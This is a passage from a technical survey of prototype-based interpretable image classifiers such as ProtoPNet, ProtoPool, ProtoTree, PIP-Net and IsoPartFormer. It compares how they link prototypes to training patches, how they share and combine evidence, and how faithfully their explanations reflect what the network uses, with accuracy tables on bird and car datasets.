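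A prototype can also be close to a real feature without matching it exactly. Peng and colleagues argue that training alone keeps prototypes close enough to real features, so they leave projection out of ProtoSolo. Its prototypes are 7 by 7 maps of a single feature, and they lay only 0.01 from the nearest real map, so they differ very little from the pictures displayed for them. The argument for omitting projection is weaker for ProtoPNet. Its unprojected prototypes had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the nearest bird patches, but at a distance of 1.36, ProtoPNet's own formula gives a similarity score of only 0.43. By comparison, the clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 1.447 against the prototype of the wrong species.

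PRISM's prototypes also rely on nearness, since Ley and colleagues omit projection.

Projection can reduce the variety of the prototypes, because two different vectors may have the same nearest patch. The ProtoPNet trained for *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* had 63 pairs of identical prototypes within the same class, and another 93 pairs that were nearly identical. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace such redundancy to the late phase of training, when cross-entropy pulls the encodings of each class towards a single point. If the patches of a class have similar encodings, its prototypes will also be similar after projection. To prevent this, they force the prototypes of a class to point in perpendicular directions.

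Neither equality nor nearness shows that the displayed photograph caused the prediction. That depends on what the network would have predicted without that photograph in its training set. Projection can't settle this because it happens after gradient descent has used the photographs of all 200 species to shape the prototype and the encoder, which was already trained on ImageNet. If someone removed the chosen photograph and retrained the network, a similar photograph would probably take its place.

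A comparison in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), which introduced ProtoTree, fits this expectation. ProtoTree's prototypes do not belong to a fixed class, so the nearest patch can come from any species. Restricting the search to certain classes could change which photograph represented a prototype, but accuracy stayed about the same, rising slightly. This is weaker evidence than retraining without the photograph would give, because the encoder had been trained on all the candidates.

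After projection, the photograph directly affects the score. The encoding of its patch is one of the two vectors in the distance calculation, so a different patch would give a different score. Estimating how much the prediction depends on the photograph having been in the training set requires other methods.

### What one picture leaves open

Even when a prototype's vector perfectly matches a patch, a person can't tell from the patch what the prototype stands for. A crop of a white pelican's head contains a colour, a beak shape, a feather texture and a degree of contrast, and the network may respond to any of them. Nauta and colleagues tried to find out which by changing one property at a time. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or contrast, bent the image along a sine wave to distort shapes, or smoothed away fine texture. They set the strength of each change so that all five moved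 the encodings by the same average distance.

The importance of a property for an image is g − ĝ, where g is the original similarity score and ĝ is the score at the same location after the property is changed. To measure the property's importance for a prototype as a whole, Nauta and colleagues average these differences over the training images. They give more weight to images with a higher original score, since changing the beak in a photograph without a visible beak would reveal nothing.

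Some prototypes were misleading. Hue mattered most to one that showed red webbed feet, though a person would probably take it to represent webbing. The test images from other species that matched it best had red feet without webbing. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue mattered little to it. It also matched black-eyed birds, because the network was responding to dark and light stripes around the eye. Four pelican prototypes looked alike to a person, but one depended mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

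The examples are more convincing than the statistics. To show that the importance scores generalise, Nauta and colleagues compared scores from training and test images and concluded that they did not differ significantly. Yet the reported p-values are extremely small, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The five changes also overlap, as smoothing the texture can blur a shape. Pach and colleagues object that a high score for hue does not show the user which hue the network responds to.

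Pach and colleagues build the distinction into the network instead. One branch of LucidPPN receives a grey version of the photograph, so it can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other receives a coarse colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it can use only colour. The network multiplies the two branches' similarity maps, so both must match at the same location. It displays each prototype as grey patches, a bar of colours and coloured patches.

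The LucidPPN paper tested the separation by randomly rotating the hues of bird photographs while keeping brightness constant. As expected, the grey branch's accuracy stayed at 80.3%. The full network fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, and PIP-Net, a prototype network without separate branches, fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. On cars, where colour does not indicate the model, adding the colour branch did not improve on the grey branch's 91.7%. LucidPPN shows whether colour contributed to a match, but it cannot separate shape from texture and is slightly less accurate than PIP-Net on birds.

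### Many patches for one prototype

A different remedy is to show more examples and let the viewer look for what they share. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, propose a method called ProtoConcepts, which turns each prototype from a point into a ball with a centre c and a size r. The similarity score of a patch at distance d from the centre becomes

s = min( log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), log((r + 1) / (r + ε)) )

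Every patch inside the ball gets the same score, while outside it the score depends on distance as before. The ball's edge lies where d² equals r. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, for example, the maximum score is 2.40, so a patch at a squared distance of 0.01 gets 2.40 instead of 4.61. A near-exact match no longer scores higher than other patches in the ball, but because these patches all score the same, any training patch among them is an equally accurate picture of the prototype.

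Training has to ensure that the balls contain patches. ProtoPNet's cluster cost uses only the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class, while ProtoConcepts sums the distances to the k nearest. Ma and colleagues set k to 10 when they applied ProtoConcepts to ProtoPNet, which covers every prototype of the class. A penalty on r² keeps the balls small, since a huge ball would contain unrelated patches. Because all patches inside a ball get the same score, the true gradient there is zero, so training uses an approximate gradient instead.

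Ma and colleagues do not use projection. After training, they use the patches inside each ball as its pictures and disable any empty ball. They then adjust the last-layer weights as in ProtoPNet. They report accuracy similar to that of the original networks and also tested the explanations on people.

More pictures narrow down a prototype's meaning only if they differ in the properties it doesn't represent. A blue wing, a blue head and a blue tail in one ball suggest that the prototype stands for blue. Ten heads of the same species share their colour, shape and texture, so the viewer learns little more from them than from a single head. Pach and colleagues similarly object that each patch still mixes several visual features, even when more patches are shown.

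### Prototypes from clusters of ready-made features

*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds prototypes from the features of DINO encoders, which are vision transformers trained on large image collections without labels. Patches that show the same part of an object already tend to have similar features in these encoders. The method discards the background patches, sorts the remaining patches of each class into a few clusters, usually three or five, and computes each prototype as a running average of its cluster. The prototypes are "non-parametric" because gradient descent never adjusts them.

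The sorting must put each patch in exactly one cluster and keep all clusters of a class roughly equal in size. These constraints keep the prototypes from all representing the same striking part. When Zhu and colleagues removed the constraints, accuracy on birds fell from 91.0% to 9.3%. Without the step that discards the background, accuracy was 64.3%.

In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the prototypes and train a small addition to the encoder, so that patches move closer to their assigned prototypes and classes separate better. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 91.0%. In their main comparison, with five prototypes per class and the same pretrained encoder, their method reached 90.8% and ProtoPNet 88.2%. The two methods differed much more in how varied the prototypes within a class were. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues draw a box around each prototype's strongest response and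 score how little the boxes for one class overlap. Their method scored 94.5% and ProtoPNet 12.0%. ProtoPNet is a somewhat weak baseline here, because with this encoder it often responded to the background instead of the bird.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate each prototype with the training patch closest to the average of its cluster. The patch represents the cluster, and the prototype need not match any photograph exactly. Every patch in the cluster contributes directly to the average, which explicitly links the prototype to the data. This link does not extend to the DINO encoder, which learned from a separate and far larger collection of images. The second stage then changes the encodings while the prototypes stay fixed, so in the finished network a prototype is no longer the exact average of its cluster, although training keeps the patches near it.

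## Sharing prototypes and combining their evidence

ProtoPNet gives each class ten prototypes, so it uses 2,000 for 200 bird species and would need 500,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers in *This looks like what?* They blame this fixed rule for many redundant prototypes and add that nobody knows how to find the best number. A small set is easier to read, but a larger one leaves room for prototypes with clearer meanings.

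### Sharing across classes

The simplest way to reduce the number is to merge prototypes after training. In ProtoPNet, two prototypes that show the same feature may lie far apart, because training pushes the prototypes of different species away from each other. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, therefore compare the scores that two prototypes p and q give to the training images x:

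similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (sₚ(x) − s_q(x))²

If two prototypes score every photograph almost identically, the classifier can use either one, even if their vectors are far apart. Each merging step removes a few per cent of the prototypes, adds the last-layer weights of each removed prototype to those of the similar one that is kept, and then readjusts the last layer. One of the resulting prototypes replaced eighteen prototypes from seventeen species, all showing a belly brighter than the wings.

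Merging prototypes gave higher accuracy than starting with a small set. With a ResNet-34 encoder, a model with 400 prototypes left after merging reached 74.7% accuracy on birds, while a ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start reached 72.6%.

*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which learns during training which classes share a prototype. The network has a pool of 202 prototypes, and each species has ten slots. A slot holds a probability for each prototype in the pool, and its score is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by those probabilities. To concentrate each slot's probability on one prototype, ProtoPool adds random noise to the values from which the probabilities are computed and divides by a small number τ before applying softmax. Without the noise, values of 1 and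 0 become probabilities of 73% and 27% at τ = 1, but more than 99.99% and less than 0.01% at τ = 0.1. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to more than one of a class's slots. Replacing the noisy softmax with an ordinary one and dropping the penalty reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 65.1% on birds and from 88.9% to 30.8% on cars.

They list these results for bird photographs with a ResNet-34 encoder:

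| Network | Prototypes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7 |
| ProtoPNet, after removing some prototypes | 1,655 | 79.5 |
| TesNet, which uses cosine similarity without sharing | 2,000 | 82.7 |

ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. It subtracts a prototype's average score over all patches from its highest score, so a prototype that matches sky throughout the image scores low. A wing prototype with a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52 scores 5.58. The change barely affected accuracy (85.5% with it, 85.3% without), but people rated the resulting image regions as more salient.

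Sharing prototypes changes how to read the score sheet. The Prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes of yellow feathers, and each has three more of its own. If the shared prototypes have equal weights for both species, they add the same amount to both logits, which cancels in the softmax. The choice between the two warblers then depends only on the unshared prototypes, even if the yellow feathers have the highest scores on the sheet.

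The extent of sharing is less clear. On cars, Rymarczyk and colleagues report that each prototype serves 2.73 classes on average. With ten slots for each of 196 car models and 195 prototypes in total, the average should be about ten classes. At test time the network sets every probability of 0.5 or less to zero, which removes any slot that has no prototype with a probability above 0.5. This may explain the difference.

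### A sequence of decisions

ProtoTree, introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaces the sum of scores with a binary tree. Each branching point has one prototype. If d is the distance from that prototype to the nearest patch in the photograph, the network sends a share of the image to the right equal to

exp(−d)

and the rest to the left. A prototype at distance 0.1 sends 90% to the right, and one at distance 2 sends 14%. An image that meets these two prototypes in turn reaches the leaf after "right, then left" with a weight of 0.90 × 0.86, or about 0.78. Every leaf stores a probability for each species, and the prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by how much of the image reaches them.

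After training, one can follow only the more probable branch at each split without losing accuracy. A tree with about 200 prototypes then classifies a bird in about eight decisions, whereas ProtoPNet makes 2,000 comparisons. The tree is small enough to print, and a person can trace an error to the decision that caused it.

The drawback is that the tree treats a missing part as evidence. One path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree could label a bird a sparrow merely because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which is true of many species. Chen and colleagues penalised ProtoPNet's negative weights to discourage this kind of reasoning. The tree is also more vulnerable to a single error when it follows only one path, because one wrong turn can lead to the wrong species,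 while in a sum the other scores can outweigh a bad one.

### Prototypes with movable parts

A prototype that spans a three-by-three block of patches can describe a bird's head and wing together, but only in one pose. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) lets the prototype's nine parts move. At each position in the feature map, a small layer predicts a horizontal and a vertical shift for every part, 18 numbers in all. The network compares each part with the features at its shifted position and adds the nine results. Because every part and every feature vector has length 1/3, the sum equals the cosine similarity between the whole prototype and the nine matched features.

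The shifts usually end between grid cells, so the network has to blend neighbouring vectors. Ordinary averaging would produce a shorter vector, which would lower the similarity regardless of what the image shows. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues instead average the squares of the entries and take the square root, which preserves the length.

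The explanation can show where each part of the prototype was placed on the test bird. With a ResNet-50 encoder, Willard and colleagues list accuracies of 86.4% for Deformable ProtoPNet and 81.1% for the original ProtoPNet, but their own experiments cast doubt on the cause of the difference.

### Positive scores and abstention

PIP-Net removes the layer of prototype vectors. As *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains, each channel of the encoder's last feature map serves as a prototype instead. At every patch, softmax turns the channel values into scores that sum to one. The network keeps each channel's highest score in the image, sₖ, and computes the logit of class c as

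ℓ꜀ = Σₖ w꜀ₖ sₖ, with every w꜀ₖ ≥ 0

Training drives most of the weights to zero. The version in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, has 768 prototypes for all classes together.

Softmax alone doesn't force each patch to belong to exactly one prototype, although *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) says it does. If a patch had 768 equal values, softmax would give each prototype a score of 1/768. PIP-Net therefore also needs a self-supervised loss, which shapes the prototypes without using class labels.

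PIP-Net has no negative weights, so a photograph without any relevant prototype leaves all the logits near zero. Elhadri and colleagues note that the network can then abstain, whereas ProtoPNet would still turn tiny differences between totals into a prediction. But the scores at each patch must sum to one, so an unfamiliar object triggers abstention only if its patches' scores are spread thinly over many prototypes or fall on prototypes with no weight. If a patch resembles a beak more than anything else the network has learned, the beak prototype can still get a high score.

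There is no projection step, because there is no separate prototype vector to replace. The network can display the patches that activate a channel most strongly, but none of them defines the prototype. The restrictions do not seem to reduce accuracy. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.3% for PIP-Net on birds and 84.2% for a dense baseline with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional encoder.

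### Transformer encoders

A vision transformer divides a photograph into patches and lets every patch draw on information from all the others. This makes it a strong encoder but weakens the link between a patch's vector and its place in the photograph. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) put ProtoPNet's prototype layer on such an encoder and found that the prototypes often responded to the background. Their *ProtoPFormer* adds training signals that make local prototypes concentrate on parts of the object.

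*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that its network, ProtoViT, was more accurate than prototype networks with convolutional encoders, especially on harder datasets. That comparison changes both the encoder and the prototype design, so it doesn't separate their effects. ProtoViT also outperformed the plain transformers it used as encoders, which is better evidence for the prototype design.

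*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for telling male from female gazelles that combines shared prototypes, movable parts and abstention. It uses a frozen transformer and 96 prototypes, each a set of four to twelve vectors with no fixed arrangement. If the network matched every vector separately, two vectors that stand for the left and right horns might both match the clearer horn and count it twice. A normalisation step therefore discounts any patch that several vectors match.

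A gazelle in profile may show only one horn, so a vector can also opt out. The network multiplies its contribution by

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − α)/0.1))

where m is its best cosine similarity in the image and α is a learned threshold. At the starting value of α = 0.2, a best match of 0.5 keeps 95% of the contribution and a best match of 0.1 keeps 27%. The prototype's score is the average over all its vectors, including those that opted out, so a missing horn still lowers it.

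On 240 test images, the network scored 0.878 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives both sexes equal weight. A plain linear layer on the same frozen features scored about the same. Here the prototypes made the decision easier to inspect with little or no loss of accuracy, but the test was small and had only two classes.

### Prototype collapse

In prototype collapse, several prototypes of a class converge on the same region, usually the most distinctive one, so a model with ten prototypes for a species can still rely on one piece of evidence. Many earlier designs penalized similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that cross-entropy can override such a penalty as it pulls the encodings of each class together.

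Their method makes perpendicularity a hard constraint. The prototypes of a class form the columns of a matrix U, which must satisfy

UᵀU = I

This means that every column has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The set of all such matrices is a Stiefel manifold, and the optimiser returns U to it after every step. The logit of a class is

Σₖ σₖ max (uₖ · z)², with the maximum over patches z

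where uₖ is a prototype and σₖ a non-negative weight. A penalty pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero, and out of an initial ten prototypes, about three stayed active for most birds and four for most cars. Because the dot product is squared, a patch pointing directly away from a prototype scores as high as one pointing towards it, which fits poorly with "this looks like that".

With a ResNet-50 encoder, the constraint raised accuracy on birds from 85.2% to 88.4%. The explanation for this gain is less convincing than the result. If all patches of a class had the same encoding, perpendicular prototypes would only measure different components of one vector, and no constraint on the prototypes could recover separate parts. Two perpendicular prototypes can also respond to the same patch if its vector lies between them. Jia and colleagues therefore add separate penalties for responses that spread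 over the image and for responses that overlap.

OPAL keeps its prototypes perpendicular by fixing them instead of learning them. Carretero and colleagues give each species five channels of its own and use each channel's coordinate axis as a prototype. As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the channels compete at every patch, and the network keeps each channel's maximum across patches. It scales the resulting vector to length 1 and predicts the class with the nearest anchor. Each class's anchor points equally along its five axes, so a class scores higher when the same amount of evidence is spread across its prototypes. If the vector's component along the class's axes has length r, its similarity to the anchor is r when all five responses are equal and r/√5, or about 0.45r, when only one prototype responds.

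An experiment with OPAL separates the effect of perpendicular prototypes from the effect of competition through softmax. Carretero and colleagues measured collapse as 0% when a class's five prototypes peak at different cells of the feature map and 100% when they all peak at the same one. With perpendicular prototypes but no softmax, collapse on birds was 77.3% and accuracy was 82.0%. Adding softmax reduced collapse to 1.7% and raised accuracy to 85.6%. In this design, at least, perpendicular prototypes alone did not prevent collapse. The measure is lenient, since two neighbouring cells on the same beak count as different places.

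OPAL's comparisons with other networks are weaker evidence about its design. The table that reports its 85.6% on birds includes a ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline, but the figures for ProtoPShare (74.7%), ProtoTree (82.2%) and ProtoPool (85.5%) are those Rymarczyk and colleagues had published for ResNet encoders. The gains over dense networks partly reflect weak baselines. Carretero and colleagues report 76.0% for a plain ResNet-152 and 80.7% with OPAL, but Chen and colleagues had reached 81.5% with a plain ResNet-152 in 2019, also on cropped birds.

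### What equal training changed

Willard and colleagues built ProtoPNeXt, a common code base for prototype networks, to find out how much of the reported progress came from new designs. They tested rigid prototypes with squared distance, rigid prototypes with cosine similarity, and movable prototypes with cosine similarity. For each combination of design and encoder, they used 12 days of computing time to search automatically for good settings, such as learning rates and the number of prototypes.

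Cosine similarity helped most. On all six encoders, the first settings tried with it beat the best squared-distance network found in the whole search. Movable parts barely helped. The table shows percentage accuracy on full bird photographs for the networks that did best on separate validation images.

| Encoder | Rigid, cosine | Movable, cosine |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.7 | 79.1 |
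| ResNet-34 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| VGG-16 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| VGG-19 | 74.1 | 74.0 |

The five-point lead of Deformable ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 therefore probably came from its cosine similarity and its training. TesNet, the most accurate network in the ResNet-34 table above, also used cosine similarity. Movable prototypes have more settings to tune and improved more slowly during the search, so a longer search might have helped them.

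The encoder matters about as much. ProtoPool's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 85.5% when Rymarczyk and colleagues replaced its ResNet-34 encoder with a ResNet-50 trained on wildlife photographs and kept the same 202 prototypes. With ResNet-34, ProtoPool led ProtoPNet by only 0.8 points. With the wildlife encoder, ProtoTree scored 82.2%, the original ProtoPNet 81.1%, and the rigid network with cosine similarity in the table above 86.4%. Neither sharing nor the tree has shown a clear advantage in accuracy. Their main benefit is that they need about a tenth as many prototypes. The evidence for perpendicular prototypes and for softmax competition is stronger, because those experiments removed one component and kept the encoder the same.

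Tuning can also reduce the number of prototypes without any sharing. In a second search, Willard and colleagues looked for settings with both high accuracy and a good prototype score, which is higher for small sets and for consistent, stable matches. With ResNet-50, they found a network with 86.2% accuracy and only 253 prototypes for 200 species. If every species has at least one prototype, then at least 147 have exactly one. For those, each species' score depends on a single comparison instead of combined evidence from a head, a wing and a tail.

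## Whether patches the network finds similar look similar

A prototype explanation shows a crop of the test photograph beside a crop of a training photograph and gives their similarity score. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

- The network found that the two patches lie close together in latent space.
- Patches that lie close together in latent space look alike.
- The likeness between the two pictures therefore explains the score.

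The distance calculation makes the opening premise true. Whether close patches look alike has to be tested, because training rewards the encoder for any arrangement of patches that separates the classes. Projection doesn't guarantee a resemblance either, since it doesn't affect which test patches end up near a prototype.

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that patches the network scores as similar should look similar to a person, and vice versa. Otherwise, the pictures would not show why the network matched the patches. The team tested each direction with a separate experiment on bird photographs.

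### A head on a stomach

The noise experiment starts with a photograph that ProtoPNet classifies correctly and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. Hoffmann and colleagues then searched for small changes to the pixels that would maximise

(mean score at a chosen wrong place) − (mean score at the original place)

No colour value could change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range, too little for a person to notice. The search took 40 gradient steps on the image and did not change the network's weights. In one example, the head prototype ended up matching the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it originally had on the head. The network still classified the species correctly, which is unsurprising because ProtoPNet does not use the position of a match.

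Hoffmann and colleagues argue mainly from examples like this one, but they report success rates in an appendix. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, they attacked the five highest-scoring prototypes and counted a success if at least one came to match some other patch better than its original one. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and on 93.0% with ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, because one prototype out of five is enough and the new patch can be on the same part of the bird.

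Adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images, lowered the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34, so few people would accept it as a remedy.

Adversarial noise fools most neural networks, including these. When the attack targeted the predicted species instead of the prototype's location, the accuracy of the normally trained ProtoPNets fell to zero. The experiment therefore shows that two patches can be close in latent space without looking alike, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in unaltered photographs.

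### Compression as a hidden clue

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and applied strong JPEG compression to their training photographs. Compression leaves faint traces that a person barely sees. A similar difference between classes could arise by accident, without an attacker, if the pictures of some classes came from a different source.

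They then compared the network's response to the compressed and the original version of the same test photograph. In their examples, the prototype that matched the compressed version best scored much lower on the original, although the two versions look nearly the same. The scores did not all shrink by the same factor. The best-matching prototypes for one version were often not the best for the other, so the explanation changed as well as the numbers. The paper gives no average for the fall in similarity, but it does give accuracies, here in per cent:

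| Encoder | Trained and tested on originals | Half the species compressed in training and testing | The same network tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The networks had learned to use traces of compression to tell which half of the species a bird belonged to. This probably explains why accuracy is higher in the middle column than on ordinary photographs. If accuracy on the never-compressed species stayed near 80% in the last column, the networks recognised only about 10% to 20% of the other birds without the traces. The explanations for the compressed photographs showed a part of one bird next to a matching part of another, and nothing in them pointed to compression.

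This is stronger evidence against the likeness premise than the crafted noise, because the explanation looked right but left out something the prediction depended on. The remedy also reduces accuracy less. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks, giving every training image a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species. The scores then varied much less between the two versions, but some difference remained. Accuracy on original photographs was between 76.3% and 77.7%, at most two points below ordinary training. However, this remedy works only for someone who already knows which artefact to look for.

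The survey by Elhadri and colleagues still lists the mismatch between the network's similarity scores and people's judgments of similarity as unresolved, and it cites human ratings that also suggest a mismatch.

### Whether the box marks the right pixels

Even if two patches look alike, the pictures can show the wrong pixels. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that a patch's vector can depend on most or all of the photograph, while the box covers only a small part of it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this mismatch in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each bird photograph, they took the highest-scoring prototype, drew its box, and searched for changes outside the box that would lower the prototype's score. No such change could affect the score if it depended only on pixels inside the box.

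The table gives results with a ResNet-34 encoder. Overtaking prototypes are those of other species whose scores rose above that of the attacked one.

| Network | Fall in the prototype's score (%) | Extra prototypes overtaking it | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 → 70.4 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 → 76.0 |
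| TesNet | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 → 75.8 |

TesNet held up best, even when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training losses. They therefore suspect that its similarity measure, a projection onto the prototype instead of a distance, is responsible. Percentage falls are hard to compare between models that compute their scores differently, but the number of overtaking prototypes also favors TesNet. Like the head-on-stomach noise, these changes are worst cases. They show that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not how much they usually do.

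Sacha and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. Their method runs each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the high-scoring region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. It also hides random rectangles in half of the training images. With both changes, ProtoPNet's score fell by only 1.7% under attack, and its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.0%. On birds, hiding rectangles alone gave most of the improvement, with the score falling by 5.0%, and accuracy before the attack was higher, at 78.6%. On cars, hiding rectangles alone made almost no difference, with a fall of 28.3% against 28.4% for the original network. The second pass makes training about 40% slower.

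A box can also include pixels that don't matter. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) attributes this to enlarging the coarse grid of scores without accounting for how the encoder works, which tends to spread the highlighted region well beyond the relevant pixels. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* compared the enlarged maps with two methods that trace a score back to the pixels through the network's layers, and found the tracing methods more faithful. The enlarged maps had made ProtoPNet and ProtoTree seem to rely on the background, and most of this apparent bias disappeared with better maps. A box on a branch may therefore be a visualisation error, and someone who deletes the prototype because of it could be deleting a good one. However, both tracing methods are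 also post-hoc.

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, raise a different objection to the heat maps. An attribution should credit a feature only if the prediction depends on it, and the credits should add up to the prediction. ProtoPNet's heat maps meet neither requirement, since they colour all 49 cells of the grid although only the highest score counts towards the prediction.

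Their alternative starts from a finished dense classifier, in which the logit of a class is the average of z·v over the patches z, for some class vector v. They split this vector into a few prototypes:

v = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

The logit is then exactly the sum of the prototypes' average scores, every cell contributes to it, and the predictions are the same as the dense network's. To find the prototypes, Tan and colleagues factor the patches of a class into non-negative components, which tend to correspond to parts such as a head or wing. They then divide whatever these components don't cover among the prototypes. The method gives up projection, since each prototype is now a piece of the class vector and need not match any training patch. The sums are exact only for cells of the feature map, and each cell may still depend on the whole photograph.

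### Encoding each part by itself

The problem is more severe in vision transformers, where every patch can draw on every other patch in each layer. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much such networks depend on these other patches. They measured accuracy again after giving the encoder each explained region alone, with all other patches removed from the input. They also retrained the last layers under the same restriction. The table gives accuracy on birds in per cent. PDiscoFormer is a network that learns a fixed set of object parts, and IsoPartFormer is their own design.

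| Network | Whole image | Isolated regions | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 | – | 91.9 |

The drop without retraining exaggerates the dependence, because these networks had never seen isolated regions. After retraining, PDiscoFormer recovered to within four points of its original accuracy, but ProtoPNet stayed almost 29 points below its own. ProtoViT's steep drop depends partly on which regions it uses, since it reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the parts found by their own method.

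They also edited the photographs, replacing the pixels of a part, such as a bird's head, with a uniform average colour. ProtoPNet's evidence for that part was still 83.7% of what it had been before the edit.

IsoPartFormer prevents this by design. It divides the bird into six parts, which it learns to find without annotations, and sends the patches of each part through the transformer separately. The outputs for part k are averaged into a vector fₖ, which the network compares with a learned prototype Pₖ for that part and class. The part's contribution to the logit is

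s wₖ (cos(fₖ, Pₖ) − 1)

where s is a learned scale and wₖ is the part's share of the bird's area. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a perfect match contributes zero and a worse one lowers the logit. Two parts can exchange information only in an extra term for that pair, which the explanation lists separately. With six parts there are at most 15 such pairs, and the logit is the exact sum of all the terms.

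Isolation lowers the main model's accuracy on birds by 0.7 points, but it makes the stated contributions much more useful for predicting the effect of removing a part from the photograph. The rank correlation between stated and actual effects was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.17 for ProtoPNet and at most 0.34 for any other network in the comparison.

Some context still gets in, because the network uses features from the whole bird to set each part's boundaries. More importantly, isolating the parts establishes where the evidence is, but not whether patches the network finds similar also look similar to people.

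### Scoring consistency and stability

Published examples of prototypes tend to be good ones, so *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposes two scores that cover every prototype in a network. Both use the positions of 15 body parts, such as the eye, breast and leg, that people marked in the bird collection.

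For each test photograph of a prototype's species, they place a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the prototype's best match and note which body parts fall inside. Let aᵢ be the fraction of these photographs in which part i is in the box. The prototype is consistent if

max aᵢ ≥ 0.8, over the 15 parts i

so at least one body part has to appear in the box in 80% of the photographs. The consistency score of a network is the percentage of its prototypes that pass. For the stability score, Huang and colleagues add random noise to each photograph and check whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. The score is the percentage of photographs for which it does, averaged over all prototypes.

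With a ResNet-34 encoder, they found:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

Across five encoders, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1 to 31.6, so at least two thirds of its prototypes did not reliably match any one body part. Its stability ranged from 53.8 to 60.4.

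Most of the improvement in the last row came from simple changes. Replacing the distance formula with a dot product, adding a penalty that pushes the prototypes of each species towards perpendicular directions, and changing the training settings together raised ProtoPNet's consistency from 15.1 to 52.9. Letting each species use only its own prototypes raised it to 67.5. Huang and colleagues made this change partly because ProtoPNet's final training step had given some prototypes a negative weight towards their own species, so a good match lowered that species' score.

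The remaining three points came from a penalty meant to fix the location problem. Early layers of an encoder preserve position information better than late ones, so the penalty makes patches that are similar or different in an early layer stay that way in the last one.

Later networks score even higher, although their encoders differ too much for a direct comparison. Tomczyk and colleagues report a consistency of 63.0 and a stability of 79.3 for the method of Zhu and colleagues, and 67.8 and 93.4 for IsoPartFormer. ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder scored 2.5 and 54.6.

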